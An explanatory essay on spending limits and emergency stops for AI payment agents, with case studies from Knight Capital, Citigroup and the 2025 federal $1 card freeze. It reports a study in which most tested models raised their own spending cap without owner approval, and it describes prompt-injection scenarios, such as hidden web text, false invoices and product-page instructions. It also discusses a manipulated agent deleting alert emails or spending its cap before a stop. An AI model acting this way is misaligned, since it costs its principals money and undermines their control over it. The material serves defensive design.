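Even without tampering, clocks disagree slightly, so software usually allows some tolerance. Farigate allows 300 seconds when it checks whether a mandate has expired. This makes little difference to a mandate that lasts a day, but one meant to last five minutes may work for ten. Farigate also records the time of each decision and uses it in later checks. Without that record, someone reviewing a dispute in August could see that a mandate from June had expired, but not whether it was valid at the time of the purchase.

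Time zones cause larger errors. Suppose a manager in New York enters 09:00 to 17:00, but the provider reads the times as UTC. In winter, the agent can then pay from 04:00 until noon, New York time. The manager will probably notice when the agent can't buy anything in the afternoon, but until then it can spend money for five hours every morning before the office opens.

If the manager corrects the setting to 14:00 to 22:00 UTC, it works until the clocks change in March, when the agent's hours become 10:00 to 18:00 local time. Software can avoid this by storing the city or region along with the local hours and calculating the difference from UTC each day. AP2's example of an execution-date limit also uses UTC. It ends one second before midnight on 30 April, which is almost 17:00 that day in Los Angeles and almost 09:00 on 1 May in Tokyo.

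Hours that run past midnight need special treatment. A warehouse might let its agent pay from 22:00 to 06:00, but no time of day is both after 22:00 and before 06:00, so a simple comparison would refuse every payment. Wang's check handles this case. A firm that also restricts the days has to decide whether 02:00 on Saturday counts as part of Friday's shift.

Public holidays are easier to overlook because the rule fails on only a few days a year. If Monday is a holiday, the office is empty but the software still allows payments from 09:00. An attacker who took control of the agent on Friday evening could spend $500 on Monday and another $500 as soon as the hours begin on Tuesday. The firm can give the software a holiday calendar, but someone has to update it each year and add other planned closures. If the office closes unexpectedly, for example because of a snowstorm, the manager would have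 to remember to suspend the agent's payments that morning.

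## Emergency stops

The office manager's one button for suspending an agent's payments could switch off any of at least four things, and switching off any one of them leaves something else running.

| What the manager stops | What ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | New decisions by that copy of the agent | Scheduled payments, subscriptions, other copies of the agent, and charges by anyone who has the card number |
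| The agent's access keys | New requests made with those keys | Payments the provider has already accepted, and purchases with a saved card number |
| The card or account | New charges that need the issuer's approval | Charges the issuer has already approved, and payments from other cards or wallets |
| The wallet contract | New transfers through that contract | Completed transfers, allowances, and payments from other wallets |

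Closing the agent's program, the obvious first step, is often the least effective one. If the agent has already entered the card number on a fraudulent shop's website, the shop can keep charging the card. Closing the program can also leave a job half finished, such as a business trip with a non-refundable flight booked but no hotel.

Revoking an access key, such as an API key, blocks new requests even if the program is still running. However, some services check the key only when a program signs in, so an open session may last until it times out.

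Locking the card blocks new charges no matter who has the number, because the issuer must approve each one. For an agent that pays only by card, this is the best first step.

Stablecoins may be held in a wallet contract, a program on the blockchain that releases money only under the rules in its code. If the developer included a pause function, the manager can stop new transfers by sending the contract a signed instruction, which takes effect once the blockchain processes it. The pause doesn't cancel allowances.

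Many wallets have only a key and no contract. In that case, the manager has to move the money to a new wallet whose key the agent has never held. Emptying the old wallet also blocks allowances and uncollected signed payments.

A single button can do several of these things in turn. It should lock the money first, then revoke the keys and close the program, and then show the manager which steps worked.

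### How much the agent spends before it stops

A stop takes effect only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to act, and after the provider has carried out the instruction. If the agent spends at a steady rate *r*, the loss is:

*r* × (time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect) + payments already under way

Payments under way are those the agent has started but that aren't yet included in the rate, such as an order the shop will charge for when it ships.

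Suppose a faulty agent with no spending cap spends $20 a minute. The manager notices after 90 minutes, takes 10 minutes to decide what to do, and needs another 5 to get the card locked. The firm loses 105 × $20, or $2,100. If a shop has yet to charge for another $180 of approved orders, the loss rises to $2,280.

Most of this loss comes from slow detection. Locking the card in one minute instead of five would save $80, while an alert that halved detection time would save $900. Donald Kossmann told Help Net Security that firms should ask AI vendors how quickly they can revoke an agent's authority. The question is sensible, but the answer covers only the last of the three delays.

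With the $500 daily cap, an agent that has spent nothing that day reaches the cap after 25 minutes, and the firm loses $500. The lock takes effect 80 minutes later, so it prevents no further loss that day. An attacker who spends the $500 within seconds leaves no time for a manual stop.

The stop is more useful against losses on later days. In the weekend attack, the agent spent $500 on each of four dates before anyone noticed. If an alert had reached the manager on Friday evening and the stop had taken effect before midnight, the firm would have lost $500 instead of $2,000.

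### Why a stop can fail

Suppose the card issuer approves a $170 lunch order at 10:00 and the manager locks the card at 10:05. The lock blocks new approvals, but the caterer already has one and may still be able to collect the money. The manager has to call the caterer and cancel the order.

A subscription service that has stored the card details sends a new charge each month, and an issuer might let such charges through a temporary lock that blocks other purchases. The manager should ask the issuer about this before relying on the lock.

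Stopping a payment doesn't cancel the order. In March 2025 the US Department of Energy was cutting the number of its purchasing-card holders by two-thirds. A technician at a national laboratory told Mother Jones (2025) that suppliers wouldn't charge for some of his orders for several weeks, by which time his card would no longer work. He spent half a day cancelling orders that colleagues would then have to place again. If a supplier has already shipped the goods, the buyer usually still owes the money.

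An emergency stop cannot reverse a completed stablecoin transfer. A signed mandate can also remain usable after a stop, because a company can check its signature and limits without contacting the person who signed it. Unless the company also checks whether that person has withdrawn the mandate, it may accept it until it expires.

In AP2, the wallet provider is a good place to stop the agent because it releases the payment tokens. If the provider agrees to refuse further requests, the agent can't get a new token from it, even with a valid mandate. Tokens already released may still work unless the provider can cancel them.

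The manager can also have the agent's signing key deleted. Without it, the agent can't use an open mandate for a new purchase, even at a shop that never checks for withdrawals. But deleting the key doesn't cancel closed mandates the agent has already signed, or stop an attacker who has copied the key from using it.

A manager can't revoke a key that nobody remembers. A developer may have left a test version of the agent running with its own key, or the agent may have created a second key if its permissions allowed it. The firm therefore needs a list of every key, card and wallet that its agents can use.

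The person with the authority to stop the agent may be unavailable, so the firm can give several people that authority. The risk is small because a careless colleague could at worst interrupt some purchases. Permission to restart the agent is more dangerous and should stay with fewer people. Alerts should go to a phone instead of an inbox that the agent manages, because a manipulated agent could delete the email before anyone reads it.

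### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 an automated system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those out for trading. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. When trading began on 1 August, that server ran Power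 Peg without a working counter, so it kept sending out smaller orders after the customer's order was complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks over about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

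Knight could have detected the fault before it cost anything. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

Once the market opened, Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The firm hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders, so the orders continued. The main monitoring tool didn't show the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

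Knight also had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC found that Knight had broken the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). Among other things, the rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, and to review those controls regularly. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

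An office agent can't lose nearly this much money, but its principal can make the same mistakes. A $500 limit on a dashboard has no effect if the payment software never checks it. The fault at Knight lasted only 45 minutes, so a faster human response would still have left a very large loss. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but it had no procedure for halting the router if it malfunctioned.

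### Automatic stops

An automatic stop uses code to monitor payments and block further ones when it detects a pattern the principal defined in advance. This removes most of the delay in noticing a problem and deciding what to do.

One such pattern is fast spending. If the agent in the earlier example makes one $20 payment a minute, a rule that allows three payments in ten minutes stops it at the fourth, after a loss of $60. The rule would not stop the attacker who can use up the $500 in three payments. A limit of $250 an hour would stop that attacker after the first $200, but it would also stop the agent if the office needed a $140 toner cartridge and a $150 lamp within the same hour.

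Repeated refusals are another warning sign, because an attacker who doesn't know the limits may find them by trial and error. However, an agent may simply retry a refused payment, as the models in the APort Vault tests often did. Such retries would often trigger a rule that stopped the agent at the second refusal. To avoid this, the software could count several attempts at the same purchase as one refusal. An attacker who already knows the limits may cause no refusals.

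Code can also react to an unusual payee. This adds little where the firm has a short approved-vendor list, since the software already blocks payments to anyone else. It is more useful for an agent that may buy from any shop. But that agent will also have good reasons to pay new shops, and each will look unusual the first time.

The SEC's order notes that Knight also lacked a control to compare the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. A firm could similarly compare an agent's purchases with its assigned tasks. This check would catch an agent that orders toner four times for one empty printer, even if each order is small, goes to an approved vendor and is placed during office hours.

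All these triggers produce false alarms. Suppose the agent makes 20 payments every weekday, or 5,200 a year, and the trigger wrongly stops it on one payment in a thousand. That gives about five false stops a year. If real misuse happens once every two years and the trigger always catches it, about ten out of every eleven stops will be false. After a few false stops, the manager may start clearing alarms without checking them.

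An attacker can also trigger the stop on purpose. A competitor could hide text on its website that makes the agent attempt ten payments to an unlisted shop. The software refuses all of them, so the firm loses no money directly. But the tenth refusal stops the agent, and the office can't order anything until someone restarts it. An attacker who does this an hour before a supplier's deadline could make the firm miss a payment.

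The firm can reduce this problem by making the first response milder than a full stop. After several refusals, the software could block new payees, lower the daily cap to $50 and send an alert. It would stop the agent completely only if spending continued to rise. Routine purchases could continue in the meantime, though a real attacker could also spend up to $50 a day.

Even with good triggers, the principal needs a manual stop, because the code can't react to warnings such as a phone call from the computer dealer asking why the firm has ordered six identical monitors.

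### What stopping costs: the $1 card limit

In early 2025 the US government tried something close to an emergency stop on its employees' spending. It cut the limit on many of their payment cards to $1, which leaves a card open but blocks almost every purchase. This was part of a cost-cutting campaign by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House initiative associated with Elon Musk.

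In February 2025 the National Park Service told its staff that their spending card limits would fall to $1 the next day, according to Natanson, Davies and Lamothe's *DOGE’s $1 spending card limit touches everything* (2025). On 26 February the president ordered a broader 30-day freeze on government employees' credit cards. That order, published in the Federal Register as *Implementing the President’s “Department of Government Efficiency” Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), exempted disaster relief and critical services and didn't mention a $1 limit. The Defense Department reduced its purchase card limits to $1 in early March, according to Defense One's *Pentagon freezes government credit cards in DOGE cost-savings push* (2025). By 23 March DOGE claimed that the government had limited 298,903 cards to $1 or deactivated them, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

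Undark's *Federal Science Hamstrung by DOGE’s Credit Card Spending Limit* (2025), which WIRED first published, describes how the limit soon disrupted laboratory work. Workers at Food and Drug Administration laboratories said that liquid nitrogen for their coldest freezers took about a week to arrive instead of coming the same day. A researcher at the National Institutes of Health paused experiments for lack of antibodies while the laboratory's mice and rats grew too old to use. A forensics laboratory couldn't pay to send evidence back to investigators, so their cases couldn't proceed.

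Some of the blocked payments were small bills that supported much larger activities. *DOGE's $1 card freeze hits research on lifesaving military gear* (Ma, 2025) reports that one federal worker couldn't pay a $619 monthly bill for cloud computing and that Social Security staff couldn't create shipping labels. The amount an agent spends is therefore a poor guide to the harm that stopping it would cause. If the office agent pays $15 a month to keep the firm's website address, stopping that payment could take the website down.

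Most of these accounts come from unnamed employees, many of whom opposed the policy. The accounts are good evidence of the kinds of work a sudden stop can interrupt, but not of its total cost or of how much waste it prevented. The Army officially confirmed one case, telling Ma that it had cut the limit on all its purchase cards to $1 and then started an exception to pay genealogists who help identify soldiers' remains.

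Exceptions only help if they reach the right people in time. One Park Service employee claimed that the region covering California, Hawaii and several other states and territories had only four purchase cards with limits above $1. A firm can avoid this problem by putting essential bills on a separate card before an emergency. If that card accepts only the web host and the phone company, with a cap just above their normal charges, the manager can leave it on while stopping all other spending.

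Advance warning led some government employees to stock up. One Park Service employee described buying "cases and cases of toilet paper the night before" the limits changed, and an Agriculture Department laboratory stockpiled chemicals. An AI agent that reads about a planned stop in the office email might also stock up, and a manipulated one could spend the rest of its cap before the stop. The firm should keep such plans where the agent can't read them.

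People also looked for ways around the freeze, such as bartering supplies with other divisions. In a small firm, employees might pay with their own cards while the agent is off and seek reimbursement later. Those purchases would bypass the spending caps and vendor list.

### Restarting the agent

The government's freeze formally ended on 28 March 2025, but the $1 limit outlasted it. From August, agencies still had to report each month how many cards had limits above $1, according to *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025) from GSA, which runs the card programme.

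For travel cards, the same agency had proposed restoring spending more gradually. Federal News Network (2025) reported that the agency told the Department of Veterans Affairs a card's limit could be raised for a particular trip until a specified end date, when it would automatically return to $1. A firm could restart its agent similarly by allowing one $140 toner order that day, after which the limit would return to zero unless the manager extended it.

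Before restarting the agent, the manager has to find out what it has already bought. If the stop interrupted an order after payment but before confirmation, the agent may treat the order as failed and place it again. The software should check the agent's unfinished tasks against the shops' and card issuer's records, and cancel any queued payments.

The agent may also still have the text that misled it. If a false invoice in the inbox caused the problem, the agent will read it again after restarting unless it is removed. The manager should remove the invoice, clear anything the agent saved from it and replace any key or card number that an attacker might have seen. The day's spending total should survive the restart, because resetting it to zero would give the agent another $500 to spend.

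Going back to an older version of the software isn't always safe. When Knight tried this to repair a fault, the fault spread to seven more servers. A firm can test the older version with the agent's card still locked, to see which payments the agent requests.

### Testing the stop

A firm can test the stop by having the agent make a series of very small purchases and pressing the button partway through. It then checks how long the payments continued and whether any pending ones went through. Each key and card should be tested separately, because locking one may not affect the others. The firm should also run the test on a Saturday evening, without telling the person who is supposed to respond. If that person takes three hours to see the alert, the detection time in the formula is three hours, even if the firm's written procedure specifies a shorter time.

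A test can also show which services depend on the agent. When Musk took over Twitter, his team froze some of its payments, and the investor Jason Calacanis later recalled the suggestion to "turn the credit cards off to see what bounces". This method finds forgotten subscriptions but interrupts them in the process. A firm can learn much of the same information from a list of the past year's charges, but not what happens when a particular bill goes unpaid.

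Tests can also cause losses. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with made-up data. One trading desk mistakenly kept using the data on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by adding a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and making that desk's system stop quoting prices after a trade. The SEC criticised Knight for fixing only that problem without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. For the office agent, cleaning up after a test means cancelling the test orders, removing any temporary vendors and restoring the normal caps before anyone unlocks the card.

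## Combining the rules, granting exceptions and changing limits

When the office agent resumes operating, each payment must again satisfy the manager's caps, vendor list and operating hours. Software has to combine these rules into a single decision to approve or reject the payment. A rule that works alone can fail if the software combines the rules badly, someone grants a careless exception, or nobody reviews a change.

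### Eight checks in a fixed order

AESP, Wang's payment system for agents with cryptocurrency wallets, groups an agent's limits into policies. For each policy, the code makes eight checks in the same order:

1. The payment is no larger than the per-payment cap.
2. The time is within the operating hours.
3. The recipient's address is on the approved list.
4. The payment uses a permitted blockchain.
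5. The payment uses a permitted method.
6. The agent has already made a successful payment under this policy, if the policy requires a person to review the first one.
7. The payment leaves the minimum balance in the wallet.
8. The payment fits within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

A payment must pass every check, so their order doesn't affect the result. But running the budget check last helps, because that check also reserves the money. If it ran first, the software would have to cancel the reservation whenever a payment failed a later check.

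The sixth check looks for any earlier payment under the policy, even one to a different vendor. Once the manager has approved a $20 box of pens, the agent's first order from a newly added computer dealer gets no review.

Blank settings can also have effects that a manager doesn't expect. If a policy has no vendor list or no operating hours, the software skips that check. But if a policy has no amount limit for a currency, the software refuses payments in that currency. A manager who forgets the limit will soon find that the agent can't buy anything, but may not notice a missing vendor list, which lets the agent pay anyone, because ordinary purchases go through either way.

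### When two policies overlap

An agent can have several policies at once, and Wang's system approves a payment as soon as any one of them passes. Suppose the manager keeps the everyday policy and adds another for a weekend event:

| Rule | Everyday policy | Event policy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | $200 | $400 |
| Daily cap | $500 | $800 |
| Vendors | Three | Left blank |
| Hours | 09:00 to 17:00 | Left blank |

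The manager wanted the event policy for hiring a hall, but the policy isn't restricted to that purchase. A $350 payment to an unknown shop at 23:00 fails the everyday policy on amount, vendor and time, then passes the event policy. Because the event policy is looser on every point, it alone determines what the agent can buy while it is active. However, the budget check combines spending under both policies, so the agent can spend up to $800 a day, not $1,300.

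Wang chose this design deliberately. Each policy is meant to grant one specific power, such as paying a particular vendor up to 100 USDC, and the agent receives all of those powers. This works well when the policies are narrow. If the event policy had listed only the hall, the agent couldn't have used that policy's $400 limit to buy toner, because a payment has to pass all eight checks within a single policy. But the principal is responsible for keeping each policy narrow.

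The software could instead require each purchase to satisfy every policy. The strictest rule on each point would then apply, and a forgotten policy could never give the agent more power. But the event policy would be useless, since the everyday policy would still block the payment for the hall. The manager would have to loosen the everyday policy for the weekend and remember to tighten it afterwards.

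Card payments already work this way when a firm adds its own software to the card issuer's rules. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe checks its spending controls first and then asks the firm's software to approve or decline. If a bug makes that software approve everything, the limits set in Stripe still apply.

PayPal combines the two approaches in the system that controls its staff's use of outside AI models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which more than 12,000 developers use. It limits what people and programs spend on AI services, not what agents buy in shops, but the same conflicts between rules arise. For access to models, each layer of rules can generally only narrow the one above. For spending, a business unit can get approval for a cap above the company's standard one, up to a maximum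 that the company has locked.

In the office, this would let the manager raise the daily cap from $500 for the event, but never above a locked $800, and the vendor list would still apply. These limits would reduce the damage from a mistaken exception. Sasidharan and colleagues, who work at PayPal, describe how the system runs but don't report how much overspending it has prevented.

### When the check cannot run

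If the policy software crashes, loses its connection or responds too slowly, the payment system has to either refuse every payment or let payments through unchecked.

PayPal's system refuses requests when its control service is down or when a spending rule in force produces an error. It carries on if only the monitoring has failed. If an updated set of rules won't load, the system keeps using the last version that worked, so a typing error in the update doesn't stop everyone's work. This is a drawback when the update is urgent. If a manager cuts the daily cap from $500 to $50 during an attack and the new rules fail to load, the agent can still spend up to $500. PayPal's administrators can see the saved version and the version in force separately, so they can at least notice that the two differ.

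If the customer's software misses the two-second deadline, Stripe approves or declines the payment according to a timeout setting the customer chooses, as Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* explains. Suppose the office keeps its caps at Stripe but its vendor list only in its own software, and has set Stripe to approve payments on timeout. Whenever that software misses the deadline, the caps still apply but the vendor list doesn't, so an attacker would have a reason to overload the software.

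Refusing every payment during a failure is safer, but it also blocks legitimate ones. If the agent makes 20 payments in an eight-hour day, a two-hour failure blocks about five. Most orders for toner can wait, but a bill due at noon could be paid late. Stripe is previewing a compromise called Autopilot, which applies rules set in advance whenever the customer's software fails. A firm with such a fallback could, for example, allow small payments and refuse large ones.

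These failures are easy to miss. A payment that Autopilot approves appears in the records as approved, and only a separate field shows that the customer's software failed. Stripe warns customers not to use approvals to judge whether their software is working. A firm that checks only whether purchases succeed could go for weeks without noticing that its vendor list isn't working.

### What happens after a refusal

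An agent whose request is refused without a reason can't tell whether to try again. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) proposes a format in which each rule has its own refusal code. In its example refund policy, an amount over the limit produces one code and an unsupported currency produces another. The agent can fix the currency and try again, but repeating an over-limit request is pointless. Ordinary software around the agent can also use the refusal codes to block further attempts.

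Detailed reasons for a refusal also help an attacker work out the limits. PayPal shows users who reach a spending limit when it resets. But it answers a request for a forbidden AI model with the same "not found" reply it gives for a model that doesn't exist, and records the real reason only in the administrators' logs.

If every refusal is final, nobody has to review anything, but useful purchases fail along with bad ones. In Uddin and colleagues' test of a daily cap, half of the normal requests failed.

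At the other extreme, a policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) requires a person to approve every payment, even when the principal gave the instruction, because a payment is irreversible. If the instruction came from content the agent had retrieved, such as a web page, the policy forbids the payment. This protects strongly against prompt injection, but if the office agent makes 20 payments a day and each review takes two minutes, the manager spends 40 minutes a day approving purchases and is no longer delegating the spending.

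Wang's system sends a payment to a person for review only if it fails every policy. The request shows the proposed payment, why it failed and how urgent it is, and it expires if no one answers. The policy check can't reject a payment outright, however large; it can only approve it or send it for review. A $201 toner order and a $50,000 transfer to a stranger would both go to the manager's phone, and the manager could approve either one.

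This depends heavily on the manager's attention. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, which leaves the manager 36 seconds for each. After a few dozen harmless ones, a tired manager may approve the rest by habit. The system doesn't limit the number of requests, and Wang lists this "approval fatigue" as a problem for future work.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

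The difference between a warning and a hard block was central to a 2022 trading error at Citigroup, which involved a human trader, not an AI agent. Citigroup's order system let a trader override a "soft" block and continue, but nobody on the trading desk could override a "hard" block.

On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, which created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks. The trader then checked a field that should have revealed the mistake. But a price feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

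A pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override all the soft warnings together, and overrode them without scrolling down. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

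Later controls held back most of the remaining order. The trader spotted the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes after it began trading, but Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million for weak controls.

Citigroup's hard blocks covered each stock in the basket but not the basket as a whole, like a $200 cap on each payment with no daily cap. A soft limit covered the total, but its message said only that the system couldn't calculate the value. The firm's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the incident.

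The warnings didn't stop this order, which was more than 7,000 times too large, though one incident can't show how often people dismiss warnings. For the office agent, the manager could allow approvals for payments between $200 and $500 and have the software refuse anything larger. The phone should show one payment at a time, with the payee and amount taken from the payment itself, not from the agent's description.

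The hard limit also has to be close to normal spending. Citigroup's hard limit was $2 billion on each stock, which the FCA judged too high to be effective. The firm cut it to $250 million three days after the error.

### Who may change a limit

A hard block offers little protection if the agent can change it. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the ten models they tested raised their own spending cap without the owner's approval in at least one run. The agent may ask for a higher cap, but it must have no part in approving one, because an attacker who controls the agent would then control the approval. The approval should therefore come through a device that the agent can neither read nor operate.

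Wang's system applies a change only if the owner has signed it, and asks for stronger proof for some changes than for others:

| Proof required | Changes |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint or face scan | Raising any cap, widening the kinds of action allowed, clearing the approved-address list |
| Ordinary confirmation | Adding an address, removing the operating hours, lowering the minimum balance, ending first-payment review, extending the expiry date |

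Wang's ranking seems too lenient on new addresses. If the manager raises the daily cap from $500 to $600, the firm can lose another $100 a day, but if the manager adds an attacker's address, the attacker can collect the whole $500 each day. Adding a vendor should require at least as strong a check as raising a cap.

A larger organisation can also require one person to request a change and another to approve it. At PayPal, a business unit's administrator proposes a new cap and a company-wide administrator decides, unless the company has allowed automatic approval for that change. Nobody may approve their own request, and anyone who rejects one must leave a comment. The system can also tie an approval to the exact change the reviewer saw. Otherwise, someone could request a $600 cap and change it to $6,000 while the reviewer was reading. In a two-person office, the owner could approve the manager's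 changes, but the manager would have to wait whenever the owner was away.

An approved change can still have unexpected effects. A new PayPal cap counts spending already made in the current period. If the office has spent $2,300 this month and the manager introduces a $2,000 monthly cap on the 20th, every payment for the rest of the month fails. To catch this, PayPal's administrators can test a draft rule against current spending or run it in "shadow mode", where the software records what the rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. Shadow mode suits a new restriction on an agent that is behaving normally, but not one meant to stop an attack.

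### Recording and reversing changes

PayPal's system saves each policy change and its log entry in a single step, so a change can't take effect without leaving a record. Administrators can't edit or delete old entries. Mavračić's format for agents' rules numbers each version, so a reviewer can compare two versions and see what changed.

With a record of past rule changes, the manager can undo a bad one, but this doesn't recover money the agent has already spent. It is usually better to reverse only the bad change, because going back to last week's full set of rules would also restore, for example, a vendor that the manager removed yesterday.

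Temporary increases need an end date, as another part of the Citigroup case shows. One of the bank's controls suspended orders for a stock once its price had moved 5%. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15%. The increase may have made sense then, but nothing prompted staff to reverse it, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years, until after the trading error. The FCA found that the original 5% setting would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

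### Agents that pass on spending authority

The office agent may hand part of a job to another agent, along with some money. None of the second agent's limits can be looser than the first agent's, so it can't have a higher cap, an extra vendor, longer hours or a later expiry date. If the first agent may pay only three vendors, and none of them is a hotel, it can't authorise the second agent to book a hotel. The manager has to grant that permission directly.

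Comparing each new agent's cap only with the cap of the agent that created it doesn't limit their combined spending, because three agents with caps of $300 a day could together spend $900. Wang's system prevents this by subtracting each new cap from the first agent's remaining budget.

Reserved money can sit idle. If the second agent spends $40 of its $300, the office agent can't use the other $260 until the software releases it. The software also has to reduce the reservation as the second agent spends, or it will count the same $40 twice.

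Wang allows chains of up to five agents by default. When any of them needs an exception, the request goes to the person at the top of the chain, with a list of the agents above the one that needs it. An agent can't approve requests from the agents below it, because an attacker who took over the office agent could then approve exceptions for every agent below it.

PayPal has similar rules for internal software that uses AI models on an employee's behalf. The software receives a digital pass that expires no later than the employee's sign-in. The pass can include a budget for the whole job, but the employee's own budget still applies. If the job has $1,000 left and the employee has $200, the software can spend only $200 for that employee.

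A stop also has to apply to every agent in the chain. If the manager freezes only the office agent, an agent that received $300 that morning may still be able to spend it.

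## Bad purchases that break no rule

Spending rules can work exactly as intended and still let through a bad purchase. On a Tuesday morning the office agent could make any of these purchases within its rules:

- a $185 toner cartridge that other shops sell for $140;
- a $140 cartridge for a different model of printer;
- a second cartridge, because the agent lost track of the one it ordered on Monday;
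- a $190 lunch that the caterer won't refund, for a meeting that may move;
- a $60 extended warranty that text on a product page told the agent to add.

Only the warranty purchase requires someone to manipulate the agent. In the APort Vault tests, the policy check approved payments to permitted recipients even during attacks, because every detail it compared complied with the policy.

Donald Kossmann expects attackers to target this gap. He told Help Net Security that they could misstate a supplier's qualities or exploit the way an agent ranks offers, and the payment would still look authorised and compliant. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* describes a viral video in which someone manipulates an agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. One video is weak evidence of how often this happens. The office agent's $200 cap would block that purchase, but it would allow a $195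 loaf from the approved caterer.

### Approving a budget and approving a choice

PYMNTS gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. It argues that the traveller has approved a budget, not every choice the agent makes to stay within it. The agent can pick the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges without asking again.

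With some invented prices, the agent might have these two options:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | $1,100, non-refundable | $1,350, refundable |
| Hotel | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Travel insurance | $180 | None |
| Total | $2,780 | $2,850 |

Both fit the budget. An agent that tries to spend as little as possible picks A. A traveller whose employer might cancel the leave would probably pay $70 more for B, since many insurance policies don't cover cancelled leave. Buying both the refundable fare and the insurance would bring the total to $3,030, which is over the budget. The agent therefore has to compromise, but the budget doesn't show which compromise the traveller would prefer.

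The traveller could add a rule such as "refundable fares only". Software can apply it if the airline supplies its refund terms as data, though some airlines may refund a fare as credit rather than cash. But the traveller would also need to foresee other choices, such as the length of a layover or the hotel's cancellation deadline. At some point it takes less effort to check the finished booking before approving it.

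Under AP2, the agent has to repeat back what it thinks the user wants before the user leaves it to shop. This can catch a misunderstanding about the dates or the destination, but it doesn't cover a choice that comes up only when the agent finds the flights.

### Shoes and socks in AP2

AP2's line-item rule lets the user approve particular goods as well as an amount. In the example in AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the user wants one pair of shoes, in either the red or the blue style, and one pair of a particular sock. The shop compares the cart with these requirements:

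| Cart | Result |
|---|---|
| Red shoes and socks | Passes |
| Blue shoes and socks | Passes |
| Red shoes and blue shoes | Fails: two pairs of shoes and no socks |
| Red shoes only | Fails: no socks |
| Red shoes, socks and a gift card | Fails: nothing in the mandate accepts the gift card |

The gift card isn't in AP2's example, but the rule excludes it because the quantities in the cart and the mandate have to match exactly.

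AP2 suggests checking the cart as a maximum-flow problem, which calculates the most that can pass through a network of pipes. Each requirement supplies the quantity the user asked for, each item can absorb the quantity in the cart, and pipes connect each requirement to the items that can satisfy it. The cart passes if the maximum flow equals both the total quantity required and the total quantity in the cart. For red shoes and socks, all three numbers are 2. Adding the gift card raises the cart's total to 3 while the flow stays at 2, so the cart fails.

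The flow calculation handles overlapping requirements, which simpler code can get wrong. Suppose one requirement accepts red or blue shoes, another accepts only red, and the cart contains one red pair and one blue pair. Code that assigns the red pair to the first requirement has only the blue pair left for the second, so it wrongly rejects the cart. The flow calculation assigns the blue pair to the first requirement and the red pair to the second, so both are met.

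The rule stops the agent from adding an unwanted warranty if the shop lists it as an item, but each acceptable item has only an identifier and a title, no price. In AP2's sample purchase, the user sets a maximum payment of $200 for a pair of gold trainers and the shop charges $199. The purchase would pass even if every other shop charged $120.

The shop's signed checkout in that sample also includes standard shipping and 30-day returns. AP2's standard limits cover neither, so a purchase from a shop that took no returns would also satisfy the mandate. The identifier will often be the shop's own stock code, so the user also relies on the shop to send the right goods.

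Some requests are hard to turn into a list of items. AP2's documentation gives the example of two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price limit is simple, but the agent would need the identifier of every seat that counts as close, possibly before the tickets go on sale. If a merchant isn't sure it can meet such a request, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

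### How far a limit bounds the damage

AP2's designers argue that even when an agent chooses badly, the limits keep the worst financial and logical effects "strictly bounded". For a single-use mandate with a $200 maximum, this is true as long as the protections against double spending work.

The merchant's signature proves that the shop made the offer and that no one has changed it since, but a dishonest shop can still sign an offer to sell a $20 cable for $199.

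The maximum an agent can spend on bad purchases grows when it can use a mandate repeatedly. A monthly mandate for 12 payments of up to $200 each allows up to $2,400 in total.

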